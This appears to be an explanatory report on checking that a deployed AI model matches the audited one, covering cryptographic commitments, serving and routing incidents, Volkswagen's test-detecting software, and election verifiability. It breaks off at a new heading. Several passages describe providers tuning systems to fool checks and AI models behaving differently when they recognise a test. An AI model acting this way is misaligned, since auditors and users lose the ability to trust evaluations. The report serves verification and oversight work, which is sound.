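# How Users Can Verify That a Deployed AI Model Is the One That Was Audited

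## What an audit covers and what users are served

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, usually by people outside the company that built it, to establish whether the system is safe, fair or as capable as the company claims. The auditor examines one version of a model, under particular settings, for a limited time. Afterwards, users get whatever model the provider serves. The provider is the company that runs the model, whether or not it also developed it. An audit report is useful to a user only if the model that answers them (the served model) is the same as the one the auditor examined (the audited model), or similar enough for the findings to hold. At present, users mostly have to take the provider's word for this.

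Ordinary software mostly avoids this problem. A security audit of a router's firmware refers to one exact file, and anyone with a copy can check whether it matches. Users of a hosted AI model never have the file. They send text to a named model and get text back. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the name leads to a service whose configuration the provider assembles at the time of the request. Voters are in a similar position with voting machines. Election researchers have spent decades on ways to check a result without trusting the machine, so elections are a good standard of comparison for what AI providers offer.

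In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts with deep access to confidential information verify the safety and security claims of leading AI developers. They warn that even with this access, an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when one of them fails, which requires someone to notice the failure.

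### From request to answer

Suppose a pharmacy offers a chat assistant, and a customer asks it about a dose. The pharmacy's software sends the question to a provider that runs the AI model, using an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The software adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the customer normally never sees. It may also add passages from the pharmacy's leaflets or descriptions of tools the model can use, such as a stock database. A filter, often a smaller AI model trained to recognise dangerous requests, checks the text and may block it. A router may choose which of several models will answer.

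The chosen model receives the text as tokens (words or pieces of words). It uses its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, to compute a probability for each possible next token. The serving software draws one token according to the sampling settings, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. If the model calls a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the text. Another filter may check the answer before the customer reads it.

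The served version can depart from the audited one at any of these points:

- The weights may differ, because the provider has trained the model further or serves a smaller and cheaper relative of it.
- Quantization, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and cost, rounds the numbers and can change the answers.
- A company can rewrite the system prompt in minutes without touching the model.
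- Filters can become stricter or looser.
- Routing can hand a request to another model altogether. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, queries on some sensitive topics went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened on average in less than 5% of sessions.
- Tools and documents change. An assistant that could search the web during the audit may lack the search later, or find different pages.
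- Sampling settings include the "temperature", which governs how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. Many services also have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its working before it answers.
- Updates can alter any of the above, along with the hardware and the serving software. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) documents one model whose declared context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, went from 1,048,576 tokens in the preview to 1,310,720 in production.

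Users cannot see some of these changes. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic also announced a safeguard against using the model to develop rival frontier models. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the original description, under which the safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and would work by modifying the prompt, by steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal state to shift its behaviour) or by a small amount of further training (fine-tuning). Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company reversed the decision within 48 hours, and an Anthropic changelog records the replacement, a fallback to an Opus model. Until then, the public description of Fable 5 allowed for a few customers to get a deliberately weakened model under the same name as everybody else.

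### Three claims of sameness

Someone who says that a served model is "the same" as the audited one may mean that the weights, the whole system, or the behaviour is the same. People often switch between these meanings, but in practice one can be true when another is false.

The same weights can be used in different systems. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share one set of weights, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model with different safeguards. Anyone may use Fable, while only vetted organisations get direct access to Mythos. A hash of the weights would be the same for both, but their benchmark scores differ. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) highlighted Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks for AI agents, where Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Each score has a standard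 error of about two points, so the gap could be partly chance, but Anthropic's footnote attributes it to tasks where the cybersecurity safeguards intervened. In another test, in which an automated attacker targeted the model's coding work, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests addressed to Fable 5.1.

Similar behaviour is weak evidence that two models have the same weights. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents, which are AI services that read, edit and run code for a developer. It measured how far the behaviour of an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, moved from the default on coding tasks when either the settings or the weights were changed. Three setting changes that an honest provider might well make moved it by a median of 4.6 to 13.5 units on a standardised scale, while three altered versions of the weights moved it by only 1.7 to 3.1. One of those versions had lost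 its tendency to refuse harmful requests, which would concern a safety auditor more than any of the other changes, but the loss hardly affected its behaviour on coding tasks.

Most audits measure behaviour, such as how often the system refuses dangerous requests or whether it treats two groups of applicants alike. No auditor can test every input, and the practical reason to expect the same behaviour on untested inputs is that the same system handles them. Most audit results therefore depend on the claim that the whole system is the same. Ristea and Mavroudis accordingly define the system as including every component that may materially affect the behaviour under evaluation. They also split any statement such as "model M is safe" into two claims. An audit establishes the first, that some configuration passed the test, but not the second, that people who use the name M reach that configuration.

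An audit of dangerous capabilities tests what the model could do with its safeguards off, so the results depend mostly on the weights. Anthropic ran its risk tests for this generation on Mythos 5.1. Safeguards can also make a system worse on some measures. The system card, as paddo quotes it, reports that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks measured slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine things outside the served system, such as a company's information security and how it makes safety decisions, and matching the served model to the audited one can't show that those findings still apply.

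Even when users are served the same system that was audited, the audit's results may not apply to them if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes estimating how much each property an audit measures differs between the test and deployment. For example, a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time in the test passes an audit with a 2% limit. If the rate in deployment is more than one percentage point higher, the audit's conclusion is false for users, even though every file and setting is identical.

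### Who wants to check, and what they can see

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sorts investigators by their level of access. White-box access means access to the weights and training records. Grey-box access excludes the weights but includes material surrounding the model, such as logs, system prompts and records of tool use. Black-box access is limited to inputs, outputs and anything else observable from outside. The people with a reason to check a served model are spread unevenly across these levels.

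| Who | What they want to know | What they can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| A paying customer | Is this the model I pay for, and the one whose test results I read? | Their own requests and the answers, plus any labels the provider attaches. A business that builds on the model also has its own prompts and logs. |
| A person judged by someone else's AI | Did the system that assessed me pass the audit its owner cites? | Often only the decision |
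| A journalist or researcher | Do published findings still hold for the public service? | Answers to questions of their own choosing |
| A regulator | Is the system that passed still the one in use? | Documents and logs, sometimes the weights, depending on legal powers |

Customers have been getting a narrower view of the models they use. With a plain API, the customer usually writes the prompt and picks the sampling settings. With a coding agent, as Lu and colleagues describe it, the provider controls both, along with the reasoning mode and the numerical format. The customer controls only the tasks and the program that sends them.

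Labels from the provider give users only limited help in identifying the model they are served. OpenAI used to return a field called system_fingerprint with each answer, meant to identify the configuration behind it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these values for six model names over two months in 2026, keeping the prompt and every setting fixed. They found between 37 and 223 distinct values per name, and the most common value for each name appeared in fewer than 19% of its answers. The values varied even for names that included a date, which researchers widely treat as frozen versions. Users cannot tell from the values whether the weights changed or the requests merely went to different machines, because OpenAI has not published precisely what the field means. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated and omits it from its newer interface.

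Job applicants and patients assessed by a model are less able to check it than its customers are. They did not choose the input, cannot submit a second one to compare, and may not know that a model was involved. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) discusses COMPAS, a tool that parts of the US criminal justice system have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often, and the developer responded with a different measure of fairness. Journalists and a company carried on that dispute, while the defendants who had been scored took no part. People in their position depend on a third party to check the tool for them.

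The literature is divided on how much access regulators have. Vadlamani and colleagues give them grey-box or white-box access and have them review documentation and logs. *AI Forensics* uses an outside regulator called in after an incident as its standard example of black-box access, since anything deeper needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model. Both can be right, because Vadlamani and colleagues describe routine supervision and *AI Forensics* describes an emergency. Oversight is burdensome in practice when a regulator cannot tell whether a system has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis see two options: repeat the audit on a fixed schedule whether or not anything changed, or treat every interaction as possibly coming from an uncertified system.

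### Why the two may differ

A mismatch can arise without any wrongdoing. Providers fix faults, shift load between data centres and try new versions on a fraction of their users, and Ristea and Mavroudis take these routine changes as their baseline case. Staff can also load the wrong file or forget a setting by mistake. An honest provider will tell the truth when asked, as far as it knows, and good record-keeping solves most of the problem.

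Cost-cutting is different because the provider gains by not telling users. Lu and colleagues note that coding services charge according to the model they claim to run, so a provider can keep the savings from serving a quantized copy, a smaller model from the same family or a distilled model (one trained to imitate the larger one) for some or all requests. This is the simplest form of model substitution, and a provider that only wants to save money may not try hard to hide it.

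A deceptive provider can design its system to pass the check. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the Volkswagen "dieselgate" scandal, in which software in diesel cars recognised emissions tests and cut emissions only while they ran. Ristea and Mavroudis describe an AI counterpart, in which a provider changes the system and then tunes the new version to give the old answers to the questions a checker is likely to ask. Passing such a check would not show that the system is the one that was audited.

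Finally, someone may tamper with the system against the provider's wishes. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, mentions rogue employees who alter the system prompt. An outside intruder could do the same or replace the weights. Providers therefore have their own reason to want verification, since without it they could give false assurances unknowingly. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a verification meeting that the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held in May 2026, makes this point about insider threats and cites Anthropic's public commitment to build a prototype that ties each output to a specific set of weights.

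### Hashes, commitments, signatures and logs

Four standard cryptographic tools appear in almost every proposal. The first is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file. The common hash function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. A file of weights that fills many disks also has a 64-character hash, and changing one number in the file changes the hash. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

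Suppose an auditor examines a model and computes the hash of its weights. The provider also wants to be able to prove later which system prompt the auditor saw, without publishing the prompt. It therefore joins the prompt to a long random string, hashes the two together and publishes the result, which is called a commitment. Without the random string, a competitor could hash likely prompts until one matched. A regulator can later ask for the prompt and the string and repeat the calculation. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) names two properties that a commitment needs. It must be hiding, so that the published value reveals nothing about the content, and binding, so that the provider cannot later claim it was made from different content.

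The auditor writes a short statement containing both values and the date, then signs it digitally with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the statement came from the auditor and that nobody has altered it since. However, the provider could commission another audit after an update, show the new statement to some people and the old one to others, and later deny that one of them existed. A transparency log guards against this by recording the statements in a public list, with a running hash that covers all the entries so far. Anyone who has kept an earlier hash can detect a deletion or a change. The log's keeper vouches only for the order and permanence of the entries, not for their content.

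The pharmacy's customer still does not know which model answered. The provider may keep the audited file, whose hash begins 7d3a, on a disk and run a cheaper model on the machines that serve the public. Every published value would remain correct. The customer cannot hash the served weights without having them, and the text of an answer contains nothing to compare with the published hash. If the provider prints "7d3a" under each answer, the customer has only the provider's word that the audited model produced it. A signature would prove who sent the answer but not how they produced it. Even with an open model, whose weights anyone can download and hash, the check covers only the downloaded copy, not the model on the server.

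A link between the file and the computation is missing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one way to supply it. A protected part of the processor hashes the weights and code at the audit and again in deployment, and a checker compares the results. Without protected hardware, the comparison would be easier to fake, because the provider's own software would report the hashes. The hardware method relies on remote attestation, a statement signed by the chip about the software loaded on it. Balan and colleagues describe a mathematical method, the zero-knowledge proof, which lets a provider show that an answer follows from the weights it committed to without revealing them. Both methods need a published hash or commitment to check against, and they cover only what went into it. If only the weights are hashed, the provider can still change the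 system prompt, the filters and the router.

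## Cases where the served model differed from the tested one

Most documented mismatches between a tested model and a served one have ordinary causes. One company entered a special version in a public ranking. Other providers had faulty servers, ran published weights with the wrong settings, or sent requests to a different model under the old name. No source establishes that any company named in these cases meant to deceive its users. Volkswagen did mean to deceive when it cheated on emissions tests, but its tested and sold cars ran the same software.

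### A special version for the leaderboard

LMArena is a website that ranks chatbots by having visitors compare answers from two models and pick the better one. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download, and a version of it ranked second on the site, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, people who tried the released model quickly noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on the leaderboard.

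Meta had submitted a different model from the one it released, under the name "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". On 8 April LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. The Decoder (2025) found that the model's answers in these comparisons were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. LMArena wrote, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then ranked the released version too, which was in 32nd place according to a user's post of 11 April included in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

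heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions. The name Meta used was accurate, and a careful reader could have noticed the word "Experimental" in it, but nothing explained that the score did not apply to the model people could download. Meta told reporters that it tries out many variants and that this one was optimised for chat. The fall of 30 places is weak evidence of how capable either version was, since voters on such a site may prefer a friendlier style, but it shows how far a test result can move when a company tunes a model for the test. If Meta had published a hash of the leaderboard version, anyone with the download could have seen that the two differed.

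### Faults in the serving system

In August and September 2025, many users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three overlapping faults.

The first fault began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a longer context window that Anthropic had not yet launched. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. The share of misrouted requests was lower on other companies' cloud services, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's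 and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

The second fault, a wrong setting introduced on 25 August, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. For example, an answer to a question in English might have a Thai word in the middle. The fault lasted until 28 August for two of the Opus models and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

The third fault was in a compiler, the program that translates the model's code into instructions for a particular chip. Before the serving software draws a token, it narrows the choice to the most probable ones, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find them. With some configurations, the method returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 hid this problem until late August, when Anthropic removed the workaround because its engineers believed they had fixed the underlying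 cause. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected two other models.

Anthropic attributes all three faults to infrastructure alone, so the hash of the weights presumably stayed the same throughout. Its own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Users had been reporting bad answers since early August, but the company could not at first tell these reports from the usual complaints, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. On 12 September, Anthropic announced on its status page that it had found the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025), and it published the full account within days. Until then, users could see only that some answers were bad. Anthropic also says in the account that it never lowers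 quality because of demand or server load, which no customer can check.

Something similar happened in the spring of 2026, this time without any fault in the model servers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes to the coding product:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before answering, from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
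- On 26 March it introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. The software should have deleted the model's earlier reasoning once, but it did so again at every turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It removed the line four days later, after a wider set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

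None of this affected the API, so businesses that called the same models directly through it noticed nothing. An auditor who compared the weights or sent test questions to the API would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code users were getting worse results. Anthropic had announced the first change inside the product, but users had to infer the other problems from Claude's behaviour. According to the press report *Mystery solved* (2026), one user, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files.

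### The same weights at different vendors

The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and many other companies sell access to the models. In theory, every vendor serves the same model. After complaints about unreliable tool calls, Moonshot began testing the vendors. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each one 4,000 requests and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service.

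The main measure is whether the vendor's copy calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's does. The score, known as F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of the vendor's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made and the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the vendor's copy also made. It is low if either share is low. Even a faithful copy can't be expected to score 100%, because models draw their tokens at random. When Moonshot repeatedly ran the K2 0905 model on its own service, the average score was 84% and the lowest was 82.71%, so Moonshot treats anything above 80% as acceptable. A second measure is the share of tool calls that follow the required format.

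Moonshot tested twelve outside vendors of K2 0905 on 15 November 2025, and two fell below the threshold on the first measure: Groq, with 69.52%, and Nebius, with 50.60%. Nebius's copy called a tool 644 times, about half as often as Moonshot's own service (1,274). The second measure was how often tool calls had the right format. Groq's always did, but Together, which had passed on the first measure, got the format right only 72% of the time. In a separate test of the newer K2 Thinking, Chutes and NovitaAI missed the 73% threshold, one of them narrowly, although both had passed with K2 0905.

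A vendor can fail these tests with the correct weights. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running the genuine Kimi K2 weights on vLLM, a free program for serving models, and getting results very different from Moonshot's. The main fix was updating the chat template, a file that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. Moonshot also suspects that outdated software causes failures at some vendors. In its 2026 follow-up, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, it attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported to wrong sampling settings. A particular vendor may still have quantized the weights or swapped the model, but a low score is not evidence of cheating because any of these causes could produce it.

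Moonshot competes with these vendors for customers, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. However, anyone with a vendor account can repeat the test, because Moonshot has published the program and half of the requests. It has since added longer tests, including one with long mathematical answers, meant to expose damage from quantization that short tests miss. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, which is manageable for a company but not for most individual users.

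### Another model under the same name

On the afternoon of 12 February 2026, a programmer noticed that OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex had become slower and felt different. The programmer turned on detailed logging and found that the answers came from an older model, "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". In a post on the forum Hacker News, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), the programmer asked whether others had seen the same.

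OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains such switches. Automated monitors look for signs of suspicious hacking activity and send flagged traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyberattacks. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic and acknowledged that it would sometimes catch legitimate work. Users could regain access by verifying their identity. The logs had included the responding model's name all along, but in-product notices were still being rolled out, so only users who knew where to look could find it. They also had to trust OpenAI to record it correctly.

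*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. It also reports that testers could not readily tell which model they were getting. Anthropic now says its apps show a notice when the model switches and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The short-lived hidden safeguard against rival AI developers had no such notice. Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders learned of it from the model's system card.

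DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, replaced a whole model in this way. It announced that from noon Beijing time on 14 September 2026, every request for its V4 Pro model would go to the smaller V4.1 Flash. Customers' programs could still request "deepseek-v4-pro" and get answers. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) notes that the change cut prices sharply and that Flash scored better across the board in DeepSeek's own tests. Even so, a business that had tested V4 Pro for its own purposes would be using a model it had not tested, without having changed its code. DeepSeek gave no date for a new Pro model.

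*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers that claim to pass requests on to well-known models, and found signs that some were serving a different model.

### Who noticed

| Case | Cause | Who brought it to light | Would comparing the weights have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, 2025 | Version tuned for human voters | Users and LMArena | Yes |
| Claude, 2025 | Faults in routing, settings and a compiler | Users noticed, Anthropic found the causes | Probably not |
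| Kimi K2 vendors, 2025 | Settings, templates and old software, where known | Users and Moonshot | Only if a vendor had changed the weights |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Safety routing | A user noticed, OpenAI's page explains it | Yes, if the check covered each answer |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Product changes and a bug | Users noticed, Anthropic found the causes | No |
| Fable 5's hidden safeguard, 2026 | Deliberate limit on some AI research | Anthropic's disclosure | Only where it used further training |
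| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | Retirement of a model | DeepSeek's announcement | Yes |

Users readily noticed that something was wrong but struggled to identify the problem. In both Claude episodes, they had to wait for Anthropic to explain because only Anthropic had the necessary records. Small changes are harder to notice, and users might never have discovered Fable 5's hidden safeguard without the system card. These cases are also a biased sample because they leave out any mismatch that no user noticed and no provider disclosed.

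### The same program in the test and on the road

The U.S. Department of Justice's January 2017 press release *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes how Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests. Regulators test cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. When the software detected that pattern, it ran the emissions controls in a mode that met the legal limits. On the road, it reduced the emissions controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

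The tested and sold cars ran the same program, with one mode for emissions tests and another for ordinary driving. Comparing their software would have correctly shown that it was identical, but the sold cars still polluted more on the road than the tested cars did in the lab. An AI model that behaves differently when it detects an evaluation would also pass an identity check, so users need separate evidence of its behaviour in use.

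Outside researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars in use. In March 2014 a research centre at West Virginia University published a study, commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, that found far higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory. Volkswagen employees spent more than 18 months offering regulators innocent technical explanations. During 2014 the company also made the software better at recognising a test, using the angle of the steering wheel, and installed the new version in existing cars under the pretext of an improvement. Comparing versions could have shown that this update changed the program, but not what the change was for. The Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. A later settlement requires Volkswagen to test its cars in normal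 use with the same type of portable equipment that the researchers used.

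## How voters and observers check an election

Election researchers look for ways to check an election's result directly, because a voting machine may run the software that a laboratory certified and still report the wrong winner. Their approach is similar to the road measurements that exposed Volkswagen. Voters can check that an encrypted copy of their ballot was included in the count, observers can repeat the count, and officials can compare the announced result with a random sample of paper ballots.

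### Why a matching hash is not enough

Election officials can compare a hash of the software on a voting machine with the hash of the certified version. Appel and Greenhalgh explain in *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing* that a program from the machine's own vendor is supposed to do this check. They add that even finding all the installed software is hard, because a modern computer has many layers of it.

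The checking program can also be faulty. *Voting's Hash Problem* (Zetter) reports that in September 2020, weeks before the US presidential election, Texas officials learned of a flaw in the program supplied by Election Systems & Software, the country's top maker of voting machines. If the reference hash was missing, the program reported that everything was fine. *On the Insecurity of ES&S Voting Machines' Hash Code* (Schneier, 2021) quotes Appel and Greenhalgh, who explain that the flaw got through federal certification because testers tend to check that a system works when people use it as intended, but attackers use it in other ways.

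A working hash check shows only which software is on the machine. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, recommend such checks but warn against treating them as evidence that the software is free of errors. Finding every error in a large program would cost more than election authorities could afford. They mention a voting system that should have held 10,000 votes but had room for only 3,000, and so lost 4,400 votes. Officials had to rerun part of the election. If the certified version had the same limit, the hashes would have matched.

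Rivest and Wack therefore propose that voting systems should be software-independent, meaning that an undetected change or error in the software cannot cause an undetectable change or error in the outcome. In a later version of the paper, Rivest (2008) tests for this with a thought experiment in which an adversary can secretly replace any software in the voting system. If the adversary could then change the winner without fear of detection, the system depends on its software. A touchscreen machine that keeps only electronic records fails the test, because nobody has anything to compare the records with. Rivest sums up the approach as verifying the election results rather than the voting system.

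Some officials instead rely on parallel testing, in which they set aside a few machines on election day and cast known votes on them. Rivest considers this a rough gauge at best. It is particularly weak against malicious software, because someone could signal to the machine whether it is being tested, and the machine could then count votes correctly only during the test. Volkswagen's software similarly changed how its cars ran during emissions tests, which it could detect without a signal.

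Rivest describes two kinds of system that pass the thought experiment. One keeps paper records that voters have had a chance to check, and the other uses cryptography.

### Three checks from ballot to result

The cryptographic systems aim for end-to-end verifiability, which means that voters and observers can check an election from ballot to result without trusting its software or staff. *End-to-end verifiability* (Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues, 2015) divides the work into three checks:

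- Cast as intended: voters check that the system has correctly recorded their choices. Only the voter can do this, because nobody else knows what the choices were.
- Recorded as cast: voters check that their encrypted ballot appears, unchanged, on a public list. They can ask somebody else to look, since the encrypted ballot does not reveal the vote.
- Tallied as recorded: anyone at all checks that the encrypted ballots on the list add up to the announced result, without learning how any individual voted.

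The public list is usually called a bulletin board, and everybody has to see the same one. Otherwise, dishonest officials could show each voter a list that includes that voter's ballot but count a different list. The bulletin board is often a simple web page. Officials can sign it digitally, so two different signed versions would prove that they had misbehaved. Candidates can also keep and publish their own copies.

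All three checks can succeed even if somebody has added ballots for people who never voted. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) lists protection against this as a separate requirement, along with "enough" voters making their checks. In the United States, the list of people who voted is a public record, so observers can compare its length with the number of ballots and look for names that should not be there. Where the list is secret, it is very hard for outsiders to rule out ballots added by insiders.

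### ElectionGuard, step by step

ElectionGuard is a free set of software tools that Microsoft announced in 2019. Makers of voting equipment can build it into their products, where it normally runs alongside the ordinary count. Benaloh, Naehrig and colleagues describe its design and early uses in *ElectionGuard* (2024).

Before the election, people called guardians jointly create an encryption key. Anyone can encrypt a ballot with the public part of the key, but decryption requires a minimum number of guardians to cooperate, for example three out of five. In the arrangement Benaloh and colleagues prefer, the voter marks a paper ballot on election day and feeds it into a scanner. The scanner displays how it read the ballot, and ElectionGuard encrypts that reading.

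An encrypted ballot contains one encrypted number for each option, normally 1 if the voter chose it and 0 if not. ElectionGuard can add these numbers without decrypting them. To encrypt a vote v, the software picks a secret random number r and computes the pair (g^r, K^(r+v)), where g is a fixed public number and K is the guardians' public key. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime number. Multiplying two pairs adds their exponents, which gives (g^(r₁+r₂), K^(r₁+r₂+v₁+v₂)), an encryption of v₁ + v₂. If three voters' numbers for a candidate are 1, 0 and 1, the product of the three pairs is an encryption of 2.

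A rigged device could encrypt 50 instead of 1, so each encrypted number comes with a zero-knowledge proof that it is either 0 or 1. Observers can check the proof without learning which it is.

The scanner then prints a confirmation code for the voter to take home. The code is a hash of the encrypted choices and other data, so it is a commitment to that encrypted ballot. ElectionGuard can also include the previous ballot's code from the same device in each new hash. Changing a ballot would then mean changing every later code from that device, and any voter with one of those codes could notice.

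So far, the voter has no evidence that the encrypted ballot contains the right choices. The code would look just as random if the scanner had encrypted a vote for somebody else. The Benaloh challenge lets the voter test the encryption. Once the code is printed, the voter either casts the ballot or challenges it. After a challenge, the system reveals the secret random value used in the encryption, or the guardians decrypt the ballot at the end of the election. The voter can then check that the contents match both the code and the voter's choices.

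A challenged ballot cannot count, since opening it reveals the vote, so the voter starts again with a new one. Nobody opens the ballot the voter finally casts, but the voter trusts it because the device had to print the code before the voter revealed whether they would challenge the ballot. Benaloh and colleagues report that some users of ElectionGuard wanted voters to announce challenges in advance, or wanted to drop challenges altogether. With advance notice, a dishonest device could behave correctly on the challenged ballots and cheat on the rest.

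After voting ends, the administrator publishes the election record, which contains every encrypted ballot, marked as cast or challenged, with the proofs. The software multiplies the cast ballots to get one encrypted total per option, and the guardians decrypt only those totals and the challenged ballots. They also publish a proof that they decrypted correctly. Voters look for their confirmation codes in the record.

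In the last step, an independent verifier program recomputes the codes, checks the proofs, multiplies the encrypted votes again and confirms the announced totals. Using the administrator's own program for this makes little sense. Benaloh and colleagues tried to keep the design simple enough that students in a first programming class could write a verifier, and the project's website linked to six independent ones when they wrote.

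Even if all the guardians and the administrator conspired, they could not produce a convincing proof of a false total. They could break the secrecy of the votes, however, because enough guardians acting together can decrypt individual ballots. A compromised scanner could also expose votes, since it reads each one before encrypting it.

### The arithmetic of a challenge

Each challenge tests only one ballot, but a device must alter many ballots to change the result. If voters challenge each ballot independently with probability p, the chance that none of k altered ballots is challenged is (1−p)^k. With p = 1% and k = 500, this is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Voters therefore have a better than 99% chance of catching the device at least once, even though they challenge only about 1% of ballots.

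The formula does not depend on the size of the electorate. A dishonest device that alters 500 ballots is as likely to be caught in a country as in a town, but it would usually need to alter more ballots to change a national result. Smaller numbers of altered ballots are harder to catch. At the same rate of challenges, 100 altered ballots would go undetected about 37% of the time, and ten would go undetected about 90% of the time. At a lower rate of one challenge per thousand ballots, even 500 altered ballots would go undetected about 61% of the time.

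These figures also assume that the device cannot predict who will challenge, and that voters notice and report any wrong vote that a challenge reveals. For example, if people who vote early in the morning never challenged, a device could change their votes without being caught.

### Elections that used ElectionGuard

The town of Fulton, Wisconsin, held the first public election with ElectionGuard in February 2020. Voters used touchscreens, and a printer produced an ordinary paper ballot and a yellow sheet with the confirmation code. Voters cast 398 ballots and challenged four, a rate of about 1%. Officials then counted the paper ballots by hand, and their total differed from ElectionGuard's by one vote. A recount showed that the hand count was wrong because a ballot had been put in the wrong pile, and after that the totals matched.

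In November 2022, 111 voters in Preston, Idaho, chose a scanner with ElectionGuard over an ordinary one. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, had written its own verifier and ran it on the election record immediately afterwards. MITRE did the same in College Park, Maryland, in November 2023, where ElectionGuard encrypted the votes of all 1,468 voters. In each election, one outside organisation checked the whole count for everybody. Benaloh and colleagues do not say how many voters looked up their own codes.

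These elections were small, and most of the evidence about them comes from the people who designed the system. The designers acknowledge that the guardians mostly followed the organisers' instructions blindly, using equipment and software the organisers supplied, so they provided less independent protection for secrecy than the design intends. The scanners in Idaho and Maryland also did not let voters check a challenged ballot on the spot with their own app.

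A verifiable voting system can still be unsafe in other ways. The Democrats in the US House of Representatives used ElectionGuard to elect their leaders by phone during the pandemic, but Benaloh and colleagues advise against online voting in public elections, partly because it leaves the servers open to large-scale attack. *The Future of Voting* (Dzieduszycka-Suinat, Murray and colleagues, 2015) concludes that any online public election must be end-to-end verifiable, but leaves open whether anyone can build a system that also meets its other requirements, such as security and ease of use.

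### Checking a sample of paper ballots

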